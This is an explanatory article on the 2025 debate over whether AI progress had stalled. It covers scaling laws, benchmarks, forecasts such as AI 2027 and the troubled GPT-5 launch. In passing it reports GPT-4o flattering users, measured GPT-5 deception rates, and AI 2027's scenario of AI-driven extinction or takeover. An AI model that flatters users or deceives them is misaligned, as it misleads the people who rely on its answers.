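# The 2025 claim that AI progress had stalled

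## What the claim said and the terms needed to judge it

In August 2025 the American company OpenAI released GPT-5, a new version of the large language model behind its chatbot ChatGPT. Many journalists, commentators and officials took the model's cool reception as a sign that progress in artificial intelligence had slowed sharply or stopped. Others, including researchers who measure what AI systems can do, immediately disputed this. The claim was most common from August to November 2025, and its many versions together make up the stall narrative.

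### Four claims under one name

The versions differ in more than tone. At least four separate claims went about under the same headline:

1. Capabilities had stopped improving, or were improving much more slowly than before.
2. Extra computing power ("compute") spent on pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, bought less than it used to.
3. Models were not becoming more useful at work in step with their test scores.
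4. Systems of this kind would not soon reach AGI, artificial general intelligence, which roughly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. (Definitions differ, and a forecast of AGI means little until one knows whose definition the forecaster has in mind.)

People seldom separated these four claims. About two weeks after the launch, the computer scientist and writer Cal Newport covered all four in a few paragraphs of *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*. He asks whether today's AI is about as good as it will get for a while (claim 1). His explanation is claim 2, that larger models and longer training brought diminishing returns after GPT-4. For claim 3 he quotes Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, who did not hear many companies say that the models of 2025 were much more useful to them than those of 2024. He finishes close to claim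 4, with the view that the newer training methods will not produce the leaps that technology executives had promised.

Each of these claims is reasonable to believe, but claim 1 does not follow from the other three. Suppose a developer pretrains a model with ten times the compute of its last one, and the new model is little better. The developer goes back to the old model and trains it further in mathematics and programming, which raises the share of hard problems it solves from 20% to 80%. A travel agency tries the retrained version and finds it no better at rebooking stranded passengers. Nobody at the developer knows how to get from this model to a system that could run the agency. Claims 2, 3 and 4 would then be true, but claim 1 would be false, because the model has become far better at mathematics and programming.

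The story is invented, but people who follow the field closely described the real situation in much the same way. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, a podcast episode from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Wiblin (2026) cites the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel's remark that models were becoming more impressive as fast as people who expected AGI soon had predicted, but more useful only as fast as people who expected it later had predicted. Wiblin accepts much of claims 2 and 3, but he rejects as "clearly completely misguided" the common media account that GPT-5 proved progress had more or less stopped and AI was basically useless.

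Claim 4 is also ambiguous, in the words "of this kind". One reader commented under Newport's essay that large language models might well level off without AI as a whole doing so, since human brains show that much more is possible. The objection is fair, so evidence for claim 4 is evidence about only one family of systems.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general models at a given date. Developers start building one with pretraining, in which they feed the model a vast body of text, mostly from the internet, split into tokens (words or pieces of words). At each point the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. According to the *International Scientific Report on the Safety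 of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), pretraining aims to give the model general background knowledge and takes weeks or months on thousands of specialised chips. The resulting model is good at continuing a text but not yet very useful as an assistant.

Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Developers use it to make the model follow instructions and answer helpfully, partly by rewarding the kinds of answer that human raters prefer. Newport likens pretraining to building a car and post-training to souping it up. This comparison assumes that post-training can only improve the kind of model that pretraining has already produced, and a large part of the dispute was about whether that is true.

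The most important form of post-training here is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The developer collects tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known solutions or code that must pass tests. The model makes many attempts at each task, the program marks them, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in the successful attempts. The method works, but it wastes a lot of compute. As Wiblin explains, a model may reason for hundreds of pages and be marked only right or wrong, with no indication of which steps mattered. The method also needs a checker, and nobody has an automatic one for judging whether a conference was well run or a piece of advice was sensible. Claim 3 is roughly what one should expect if skill gained on checkable tasks does not carry over to other tasks, and doubtful if it does.

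This kind of training produced reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Earlier models mostly answered straight away. Running a finished model is called inference, and reasoning models made inference scaling practical, which means getting better answers by using more compute on each question. A reasoning model can work for a minute, or for much longer if someone pays for the compute. A developer pays for training once, but for inference every time someone asks a question. A high score that takes an enormous amount of thinking time therefore shows a real capability, but few customers may ever pay to use it.

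By early 2026 there was broad agreement that the source of progress had shifted. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 experts, attributes the gains since January 2025 increasingly to post-training and to extra compute at the time of use. Earlier gains had come largely from bigger models with more data and more initial training. Wiblin sees this as part of a longer pattern in which companies scale up one ingredient until the returns fall off, then find another. As long as they keep finding one, claim 2 can be true of each ingredient in turn while claim 1 stays false. He does not pretend to know how long that will last.

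### What a scaling law predicts

Claim 2 leans on the idea of a scaling law, a fitted curve that relates a model's prediction error to its size, its data and its training compute. The classic source is a paper from OpenAI by Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. (One of the colleagues was Dario Amodei, who now runs the rival company Anthropic.) They trained many models, the largest about two million times the size of the smallest, and found that the error fell along three simple curves:

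L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

L(D) = (D_c / D)^0.095

L(C) = (C_c / C)^0.050

Here L is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. The less probability the model gave to the tokens that came next, the higher the loss. N is the number of parameters, D is the number of tokens in the training data, and C is the compute, assuming the developer divides it well between model size and data. N_c, D_c and C_c are fitted constants. Each curve holds only while the other inputs are not in short supply, so a developer who makes a model eight times larger also needs about five times as much data.

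The exponents are small, so doubling the parameters or the compute lowers the loss only slightly. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^-0.076, or about 0.95, a cut of 5%. Doubling the compute cuts the loss by a little over 3%. Halving the loss through compute alone takes twenty doublings, or about a million times as much compute.

So diminishing returns were part of the law from the beginning, as Kaplan and colleagues point out. If a model has a loss of 3.0, ten times the compute lowers it to about 2.67, and another tenfold increase lowers it to about 2.38. The second step takes ten times as much compute as the first and reduces the loss by less. Someone who observed in 2025 that extra pretraining compute helped less than before could therefore have been describing what the law predicts. Claim 2 adds something new only if it means that the loss had begun to fall more slowly than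 the curve predicts, or that the loss was still on the curve but a given fall no longer brought the abilities people wanted.

The paper predicted the first of these, saying that the curves would bend eventually because human language is partly unpredictable and no model can reduce its loss to zero. It also pointed out that two of its equations eventually conflict. If developers follow its compute recipe, data grows slowly, and at some point the compute curve predicts a lower loss than that much data can support. The paper estimated that this would happen at around a trillion parameters and a trillion tokens, but warned that the figures could be off by a factor of ten in either direction. *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024) describes a later version of the formula, from 2022, with a separate term for the loss of an ideal model, which no amount of scale removes.

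The scaling law does not cover the stronger form of claim 2, which concerns abilities. Loss measures error in predicting text, not whether a model can fix a program or save an accountant an afternoon of work. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would mean better performance on tasks people care about, and added that a smooth curve might hide sudden changes in what a model can do. A 5% cut in loss might bring a new skill, or nothing that a user would notice. Their curves also describe only pretraining, so they cannot show how much reinforcement learning or longer thinking will improve a model.

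### Benchmarks, time horizons and Epoch's index

Claim 1 is about capabilities, so testing it requires a way to measure them. The simplest is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, usually reported as the percentage that a model gets right. Benchmark saturation is the point at which scores are so near the maximum that the test can no longer show large gains. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) reports that most benchmarks reach saturation within years or even months. In one of the paper's examples, the reasoning models o1 and o3 would probably both ace WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, though o3 is the better model. A benchmark can also be too hard to show a difference between models. In the paper's other example, OpenAI's first two GPT models would both score zero on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, though the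 second was much more capable.

Saturated benchmarks make it hard to tell whether progress has slowed. A model that moves from 96% to 97% on one looks disappointing, whatever it can do elsewhere. It is also hard to compare the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 with the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 on any one test, because most benchmarks on which GPT-3 scored anything worth reporting were saturated before GPT-5 arrived, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field.

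One way round the problem is to measure tasks by how long they take people. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, does this with its time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, set out the method. They assembled 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The easiest take a person a second or so, and the longest run to many hours. They paid experienced professionals to do most of them against the clock, and estimated the rest. Then they gave each AI model about eight tries at every task, counted successes, and fitted this curve:

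probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and equals one half when the quantity in brackets is zero. The variable t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the model has an even chance of success, so h is its 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the same curve crosses 80%, and it is always shorter than h.

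People often misread this number. A horizon of two hours refers to how long the tasks would take a person, and the model usually finishes them much faster. It also doesn't mean that the model can do whatever an employee does in two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares the human standard to a new hire or freelancer without background knowledge of the job, and the tasks are cleaner than most real work. The figure is also imprecise. In a note by one of the original paper's main authors, METR (2026) puts the usual margin of error at a factor of about two in each direction, so a small gap between two neighbouring models is almost meaningless, but the slope over several years is much more informative.

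Even the slope needs careful interpretation. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), by two statisticians at Berkeley, found that tasks between about 2 and 30 minutes long hardly differ in difficulty for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases in the horizon.

The other way round saturation is to join many benchmarks into one scale, as Epoch AI does with its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI. The idea comes from school testing, where examiners compare pupils who sat different papers. For each model and each benchmark the index assumes that

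expected score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and α the benchmark's slope, which determines how quickly scores climb as capability rises. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should get 50%. Because many models have taken several of the same tests, a computer can estimate all the Cs, Ds and αs together, and two models can then be compared even if they never took the same test. The C is the model's ECI.

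The scale is arbitrary and has no maximum. Epoch AI fixes it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Only differences between scores are meaningful, and when the index launched, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's time horizon. Estimates shift a little whenever new results come in, so the same model can have slightly different scores in two editions. The method treats capability as a single number, so a model that is superb at programming and poor with images gets a middling score. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification, which they chose to see how well it would work.

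The time horizon and the ECI both rest mainly on tasks that a program can grade, and those are the tasks that suit reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. METR concedes that it is hard to build an automatically graded test that does not overstate the abilities of models trained this way. If both measures rise together, that is good evidence against claim 1 for the kinds of task they contain, though weaker than if the measures were independent. It is poor evidence about how the models perform in office work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the fact that results on tests before release do not reliably predict how useful a system will be in practice. Judging claim 3 therefore requires observing people who use these models in their jobs.

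## High expectations and early disappointments, late 2024 to July 2025

People expected each new whole number in OpenAI's GPT series to bring a large improvement. GPT-2 had surprised researchers in 2019 by writing coherent paragraphs, GPT-3 could more or less follow instructions, and GPT-4, released in March 2023, could pass a bar exam and help a programmer. The forecaster Wildeford writes in *GPT-5* that OpenAI then struggled to find a model worthy of the next number, and he repeats rumours that it considered and rejected o1, o3 and GPT-4.5 for the name. In hindsight, he thinks o1 should have been called GPT-5, because it came closest to a change on the scale of GPT-3 or GPT-4. Anyone who followed only the whole-number releases had been waiting for more than two years, and would judge GPT-5 by how big a jump they remembered GPT-4 being.

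### The effect of o1 and o3

OpenAI released a preview of o1 in September 2024 and demonstrated o3 on 20 December. o3's score on ARC-AGI caused particular excitement. ARC-AGI is a set of visual puzzles that François Chollet designed to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one into the other, and applies it to a new grid. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much compute. Chollet called the result "a surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities".

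Chollet also gave reasons for caution. OpenAI had trained the model on 75% of the public practice puzzles, and nobody outside the company knew how much that had helped. To get the higher score, o3 made 1,024 attempts at each puzzle, which cost an estimated $4,560 per puzzle, while a person would do one for about $5. Many cheap programs from an open competition, combined, could already score 81% on another hidden set. Chollet did not think o3 was AGI, and he expected it to score below 30% on the next version of the test. When OpenAI finally released o3, on 16 April 2025, it confirmed that this version differed from the one ARC Prize had tested.

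Even so, the speed of the improvement made a rapid take-off seem possible. If a few months of reinforcement learning could improve models this much at puzzles and mathematics, perhaps a few more would do the same for everything else. Wiblin explains that this hope had a precedent, since training models to follow instructions had improved them on almost every kind of request, including kinds the training hardly covered. According to Wildeford, the December demonstration led people to think that 2025 might bring extremely fast progress. He found the eventual release slow and underwhelming by comparison.

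### What Altman, Amodei and Hassabis said

The heads of the three leading laboratories encouraged these hopes, though less uniformly than people later remembered. On 5 January 2025, OpenAI's chief executive wrote in *Reflections* that the company was now "confident we know how to build AGI", in the sense it had always given the term (Altman, 2025). He added that the first AI agents might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. He set no date for AGI. VentureBeat (2025) gives OpenAI's definition of AGI as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which is vague enough that people could disagree about when it has been met.

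Two weeks later, Altman tried to calm enthusiasts who had concluded from employees' hints and a post by the writer Gwern Branwen that OpenAI had secretly built AGI. Their conclusion was somewhat understandable, given what he had written on 5 January. Altman replied that the company had not built AGI and would not release it the next month, and that his followers should cut their expectations "100x" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman tells AI fans to lower their expectations as rumors swirl*).

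Dario Amodei of Anthropic gave the most specific forecast. At Davos that January he said that AI might be better than almost all humans at almost everything by 2027 or not much later, though he did not claim to know the year. In its March recommendations to the White House on AI policy, Anthropic (2025) wrote that "powerful AI" could emerge "as soon as late 2026 or 2027". On the web page announcing the submission, it wrote less carefully that it expected such systems in "late 2026 or early 2027". It defined powerful AI as systems that would match Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and work alone on a problem for days or weeks.

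On 23 January 2025, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said that AGI was "probably three to five years away" and that he did not expect any laboratory to reach it that year (Kantrowitz, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis*). The missing capabilities he listed included long-term memory, hierarchical planning and the ability to come up with a new scientific hypothesis. He wanted a system that could have invented Go, not just one that could play it at world-champion level. By 18 March, his estimate was five to ten years (Burleigh, 2025, *Google DeepMind CEO says that humans have just over 5 years before*).

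None of these forecasts required GPT-5 to be anything like AGI, but someone reading the headlines could have expected the next big model to be a major step towards it.

### AI 2027 and what its authors believed

In April 2025 a small group called the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed story about the near future. Its lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, had worked at OpenAI until 2024. In the story, coding agents become good enough in 2027 to speed up AI research. Each generation of AI helps build the next, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. The result is either human extinction or rule by a small group of executives and officials, depending on how well people have controlled the systems.

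The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* reached more people than almost any earlier forecast about AI. According to the project's post on the reactions, the website had almost a million visitors within a few weeks, and one long interview had 166,000 viewers. Team members appeared on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork* and on Glenn Beck's show, and gave talks at Harvard and OpenAI.

Many of these people took the title as a prediction, but the team that wrote it expected events to move more slowly. Kokotajlo's median for the explosive phase had moved from 2027 to 2028 during the writing, and other members' medians ran into the early 2030s. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the team, is subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated" and suggests reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), co-author Lifland says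 the team had still regarded 2027 as close to the single most likely year.

The most likely year for an event can be earlier than the median year. Suppose a forecaster gives 2027 a 20% chance, 2028 and 2029 15% each, and spreads the other 50% over the following decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the event has a 50% chance of happening in 2030 or later.

The group had also published *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), which estimated when a leading company would have a "superhuman coder". This was defined as an AI that does the coding work of the company's best engineer 30 times as fast, with 5% of the company's compute being enough to run 30 copies for every human research engineer. In the story it arrives in 2027. Lifland's median was 2030, with an 80% range from 2026 to beyond 2050. Jurkovic, who was not an author of the story, gave 2028, and three professional forecasters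 together gave 2033. In May, after criticism of the method, Lifland revised his two models, which made the median of each two years later.

The story begins with agents improving gradually through 2025 and 2026, so even someone who believed all of it had no reason to expect a dramatic leap from GPT-5 in August 2025.

### Orion, GPT-4.5 and the delays

The disappointments had begun before o3. On 9 November 2024 the news site The Information reported that employees who had tried OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, found it a smaller improvement over GPT-4 than GPT-4 had been over GPT-3, and not reliably better at programming. Four days later Bloomberg reported that Google and Anthropic were also getting less than they had hoped from their newest models. Altman answered on X that "there is no wall". According to *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence*, The Wall Street Journal reported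 in December that GPT-5 was late and that the project was straining OpenAI's supply of compute.

These stories relied on unnamed employees, but Altman soon confirmed part of them. On 12 February 2025 he posted that OpenAI would release Orion as GPT-4.5, its last model without a built-in chain of thought. GPT-5 would be a system that combined the company's GPT and reasoning models, including o3. People had expected GPT-5 to be a much larger model than GPT-4, but OpenAI now planned to build it mostly from what it already had.

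GPT-4.5 came out on 27 February. Developers paid $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times the price of GPT-4o. The model had broader knowledge and a more natural manner than GPT-4o, and OpenAI's testers preferred its answers on about 57% of everyday questions. It scored below the much smaller o3-mini on hard mathematics and science. Altman warned that it was "a giant, expensive model" that would not "crush benchmarks". In April, OpenAI told developers that it would end their access to the model in July.

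Many people saw GPT-4.5 as a failure because it did not advance the state of the art. Wildeford considers this unfair, since it was not a reasoning model and OpenAI never meant it to beat one. The fair comparison is with GPT-4o. GPT-4.5 was somewhat better, but at an enormously higher price and with, by most accounts, about ten times GPT-4's training compute. This modest improvement was the best public evidence before August for claim 2, that pretraining yielded smaller gains than it used to, but it was poor evidence for claim 1 because o3 had already far surpassed GPT-4.5 by other means.

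OpenAI then delayed GPT-5 again. On 4 April Altman said it was a few months away, partly because joining everything together was harder than expected. He also said it would be much better than OpenAI had originally thought. In the meantime the company released o3 and o4-mini, which topped the leaderboards.

### Llama 4 and Behemoth

Meta also had a bad spring. On 5 April it released two Llama 4 models and previewed a third, Behemoth, with about two trillion parameters. One of the released models, Maverick, immediately took second place on LMArena, a site where visitors vote for the better of two anonymous answers. It then emerged that Meta had entered a version tuned for conversation, which the public could not download. When LMArena tested the public version, it ranked around 32nd.

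Meta did not release Behemoth. On 15 May The Wall Street Journal reported that the company had postponed it from April to June and then to the autumn or later, because its engineers were struggling to improve it enough to justify a release. The delay resembled what had happened with Orion, but the problem may have been specific to Meta, since Google and Anthropic released strong new models in the same months. Outside observers could not tell whether Behemoth had reached a limit of pretraining or Meta had made mistakes in building it.

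### The Illusion of Thinking

In early June six researchers at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, and many people took it as proof that reasoning models do not really reason. Gary Marcus asked in a headline whether it was a knockout blow for large language models.

The researchers distrusted the usual mathematics tests because a model may have seen the answers in training, so they used four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. With n discs the shortest solution takes 2^n − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves and ten need 1,023. A program checked every move the models wrote down.

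On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as their reasoning counterparts or better. The reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but beyond a certain size both kinds solved none. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models oddly began to write less, although they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi hardly helped.

Within days Alex Lawsen, who worked at the foundation Open Philanthropy, replied with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, listing the AI model Claude Opus as his co-author. He made three objections. Some of the river-crossing puzzles were impossible because the boat was too small, but the researchers had counted failures to solve them as errors. The longest Tower of Hanoi solutions were longer than the models' output limit allowed. When he asked for a short program that would print the moves,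 instead of the moves themselves, several models wrote one that worked for 15 discs.

Lawsen later said that he had written the reply partly as a joke, and it contains mistakes of its own. His point about the impossible puzzles is correct, but his point about space applies only to the larger towers. Ten discs take 1,023 moves. If each move takes about ten tokens to write, the solution needs some 10,000 tokens, well within the 64,000 that the Apple team allowed, and the models were already failing there. So the models did have trouble with long, exact, repetitive work. People are bad at this too, and would do better to write a program. The experiment identified a weakness in the models of 2025, but it did not compare them with the models of 2024, so it could not show that progress had slowed.

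### Earlier walls

The claim that AI had hit a wall was already old by late 2024. In his essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, published on 10 March 2022, Marcus argued that making networks bigger would not give them understanding or make them reliable. ChatGPT was released that November and GPT-4 the next March. GPT-4 could do a great deal that earlier models could not, but it still made things up, which had been much of Marcus's complaint.

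In October 2023 Bill Gates told the German newspaper *Handelsblatt* that there were reasons to think the GPT models had reached a plateau, though he allowed that he might be wrong. He was partly right, because the next much larger GPT model, GPT-4.5, was underwhelming. But he did not foresee that OpenAI would find another way to improve its models, as it did with o1 eleven months after his remark. The Orion reports of November 2024 brought a debate in Silicon Valley about whether developers were running out of good text to train on. OpenAI demonstrated o3 about six weeks after the first report.

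This record should make anyone hesitate before claiming that AI progress has stalled, but three cases do not prove that the next such claim will be wrong. In the two later cases, further progress depended on an invention that nobody could have counted on.

### What one could reasonably believe on 6 August 2025

Altman's last remarks before the launch both lowered and raised expectations for GPT-5. On 19 July, after an experimental OpenAI model had reached gold-medal standard on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, he wrote that he wanted to "set accurate expectations" for GPT-5, which would not have that ability. A few days later he told the podcaster Theo Von that GPT-5 had perfectly answered a question he could not answer himself, and that he had felt useless compared with it. On 6 August he posted a picture of the Death Star, the planet-destroying weapon from *Star Wars*,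 without explanation.

How large an advance GPT-5 seemed would depend on which model it was compared with. It was almost certain to look like an enormous advance over GPT-4, but probably only a modest one over o3, which had been out for less than four months. Claim 2 was plausible by then, at least for OpenAI's and Meta's largest models. Claim 3 also had some support, most recently from a METR trial in July in which AI tools made experienced programmers slower. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus had begun the year expecting AGI in July 2031, and Wildeford's median was 2033, so neither forecast depended on GPT-5 being a breakthrough.

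Ordinary progress could be roughly quantified. Lifland and Jurkovic had taken two growth rates from METR's data: a doubling of the time horizon every 7 months since 2019, and every 3.5 months since 2024, though the faster rate was based on few models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in late February, had an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Five and a half months later, the best model would have an 80% horizon of about 26 minutes at the slower rate, or about 45 minutes at the faster one. For the more familiar 50% horizon, Wildeford's forecasting model predicted that GPT-5 would reach 2 hours 54 minutes, with a 90% range from 1.4 to 4.4 hours. On his forecast, a result well below that range would have been a sign of a slowdown, and a result well above it would have been a sign that the fast take-off people had imagined in December was under way.

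## The launch of GPT-5 in August 2025

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. The name covered several models. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Introducing GPT-5* (2025), a fast model answered most questions in ChatGPT and a slower reasoning model, GPT-5 Thinking, handled the harder ones. Subscribers to the $200-a-month Pro plan also got GPT-5 Pro, which used even more compute on each question by reasoning along several lines in parallel. When users reached their usage limit, smaller "mini" models took over.

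### How the router worked

Software called the router decided which model would answer. It based the choice on the type of conversation, the complexity of the question, the tools an answer would need, and any request for effort, such as "think hard about this". OpenAI kept training it on user behavior, such as switching models by hand, and on whether the answers were correct.

OpenAI built the router so that ChatGPT's users would no longer have to choose from a menu of names such as GPT-4o, o3 and o4-mini. The software developer Willison (2025), in *The surprise deprecation of GPT-4o for ChatGPT consumers*, writes that many people stayed with the default, GPT-4o, and so missed a year's worth of improvements.

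But if the router classified a hard question as easy, the user got the fast model's answer, and at first ChatGPT did not show which model had written it. Ethan Mollick, a business-school professor with early access, found that GPT-5 treated one of his test problems as easy about two-thirds of the time. Mowshowitz's *GPT-5s Are Alive* quotes Mollick's complaint that people who asked "GPT-5" sometimes got the best AI available and sometimes one of the worst, perhaps within the same conversation. Jiaxuan You, a computer scientist who studies routing, suspected that the router even split single questions between models, which would explain small contradictions in the answers. He told Goldman (2025), in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI*, that he could not confirm this.

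OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5 for developers* (2025) explains that developers who connected their own programs to GPT-5 got the reasoning model directly, without a router, and could set how long it should think. People could therefore honestly report different results for "GPT-5", because a free user was mostly judging the fast model, a careful subscriber was judging GPT-5 Thinking, and a programmer was judging the reasoning model at whatever setting the program used.

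### What OpenAI claimed

At a press briefing before the release, Altman called GPT-5 a "major upgrade" and a "significant step along the path to A.G.I.", according to *Slaughterhouse GPT-5* (2025), an article in the news outlet Puck. He also compared using it to talking to a "PhD-level expert", and the launch post promised a helpful friend with "PhD-level intelligence". That same week, he said AGI was not a very useful term.

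GPT-5's headline scores were 94.6% on AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for strong school pupils), 74.9% on SWE-bench Verified (a test of fixing real software bugs), and 46.2% on the hard version of OpenAI's own health test. OpenAI also claimed that, with web search on, the fast model's answers were about 45% less likely than GPT-4o's to contain a factual error, and the reasoning model's were about 80% less likely than o3's.

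OpenAI produced all these figures itself, and some are less impressive in context. The company left out 23 of the 500 SWE-bench problems because they would not run reliably on its computers. If those count as failures, GPT-5's score drops from 74.9% to about 71.5%, and *GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* gives 74.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1. Comparing GPT-5 with o3 on accuracy also flatters GPT-5, because o3 made things up unusually often. On one test without web search, 23.5% of o3's factual claims were wrong, against 2.8% for GPT-5. The older GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering, had an error rate of 6.7% on that test and did slightly better than GPT-5 on two similar ones. OpenAI had largely fixed a fault that came with its reasoning models, which is valuable to users but is a different kind of progress from solving harder problems.

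### The first week

The problems began during the livestream on 7 August, when OpenAI showed charts with bars that didn't match their numbers. FlowingData's *OpenAI botches the charts in GPT-5 introduction* (2025) lists the errors. On the SWE-bench chart, the bar for o3's 69.1% was the same height as the bar for another model's 30.8%, and the bar for GPT-5's 52.8% without reasoning was taller than both. On a chart about deception, a bar marked 50.0 was shorter than one marked 47.4. Altman called the charts a "mega chart screwup" and blamed tired staff.

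The first chart had the right numbers, but its bars were drawn incorrectly, which made GPT-5 look better than it was. The second chart gave the wrong deception rate for GPT-5. PC Gamer's *OpenAI's performance charts in the GPT-5 launch video are such a mess* reports that OpenAI later corrected the rate to 16.5%, which fits the bar in the video, so the printed figure had made the model look worse than it was. Altman said that the written launch post had been accurate throughout.

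Futurism's *Off the Charts* describes how quickly users exposed errors in pictures and diagrams attributed to GPT-5. Maps with garbled place names became a favourite joke. These errors were poor evidence about GPT-5 because, as Willison points out in his review of the new models, they did not generate images. OpenAI still used separate image models for that.

On 8 August Altman disclosed a more serious fault that users could not see: the autoswitcher, the part of the router that moves a question from one model to another, had been "out of commission for a chunk of the day" on 7 August, so GPT-5 had "seemed way dumber". He did not give details, but presumably the fast model had been answering questions that should have gone to the reasoning model, and many people formed their first impression of GPT-5 from the weaker of the two.

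As soon as an account received GPT-5, ChatGPT removed GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-4.5, o3 and several other older models from its menu, and old conversations reopened in the nearest new equivalent. Developers kept access to the older models, but ordinary users lost it without notice. One Reddit post that called the change a bait-and-switch got 10,000 upvotes. "4o wasn't just a tool for me," the user wrote, and described how the model had helped with anxiety and depression.

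OpenAI gave in to complaints within a day. On Friday 8 August, in a Reddit question session, Altman promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to the $20-a-month Plus plan. Willison copied the promise onto his blog at noon that day, although Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* dates it to Sunday. On Saturday OpenAI put GPT-5 Thinking and GPT-5 Pro in the main menu and let users check which model had answered. Users had also complained about tight limits on reasoning, because many subscribers thought a temporary restriction was permanent. Altman now said that paying users could expect 3,000 reasoning messages a week. By Tuesday 12 August GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users.

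Two days later, Altman admitted to ten reporters over dinner that the company had "screwed some things up". Platformer's *My dinner with Altman* calls the episode the largest user backlash in OpenAI's history.

### What people were complaining about

Much of the anger had nothing to do with how capable GPT-5 was. Fortune (2025) describes users who found the new model cold, more like an "overworked secretary" than a friend, and quotes one who had lost an "only friend overnight". Willison quotes a Reddit user who relied on GPT-4o for role play and creative collaboration and did not need a model built for programmers.

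OpenAI had made part of this change on purpose, training GPT-5 to flatter people less than GPT-4o did. On prompts designed to provoke flattery, the share of sycophantic replies fell from 14.5% to under 6%. OpenAI warned in its launch post that such reductions can make users less satisfied, so users could see a successful fix as a worse product. Altman said that only a very small percentage of users had intense relationships with a model, but he promised a warmer GPT-5. None of these complaints is evidence for claim 1, that capabilities had stopped improving.

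The complaints about ability are more relevant. VentureBeat's *OpenAI returns old models to ChatGPT* collects several from the first day. One user posted a failed attempt to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, where x is 0.79. Programmers showed tasks that Claude Opus 4.1 completed in one attempt and GPT-5 did not. These failures were real, but users had picked them out from an enormous number of conversations, and screenshots seldom showed which model had answered. The router was also broken that day, so a wrong answer to simple arithmetic was weak evidence of what GPT-5 Thinking could do.

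People who chose the reasoning model themselves gave more useful evidence, and they disagreed. The mathematician Daniel Litt saw at most a very slight improvement over o3 in mathematics, but he found web search much better, and it turned up a reference he had been trying to find for days. Nabeel Qureshi, another tester, thought GPT-5 Thinking was sometimes better than o3 and sometimes worse. He considered GPT-5 Pro the smartest model on the market for complex questions and could not see the plateau others described. A programmer who posts as Taelin reported that GPT-5 had solved several very hard debugging problems that no earlier AI could. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, was disappointed and still preferred Claude.

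Reviewers with early access were generally more positive. The economist Tyler Cowen found GPT-5 very fast and much better than o3 on his subjects. Mollick called it "a very big deal" after it turned one vague sentence into a working program for designing buildings in 3D. Willison had used the models daily for two weeks, and they had become his favourites because they rarely made mistakes, though he did not find them a dramatic leap. Such reviewers may be too friendly to the company that invites them, but they had the advantage of trying GPT-5 before the router failed.

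Mowshowitz judged GPT-5 to be a good but not great set of models with a botched launch. In his view, the reasoning and Pro versions were substantial upgrades, while the basic one was hardly smarter than GPT-4o in typical use. That fits most of the evidence and explains why a Reddit user with a free account and a mathematician with a subscription could both be disappointed for different reasons.

### Demand after the launch

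In the same week, Altman said that traffic from developers had doubled within 24 hours of the launch, and that revenue from them had roughly doubled within 48 hours. These are OpenAI's own figures, and nobody outside the company checked them. Some of the increase must have come from curiosity, because developers test every major model when it appears. Still, they were paying for each use, and there is no sign in the figures that they were turning away from GPT-5.

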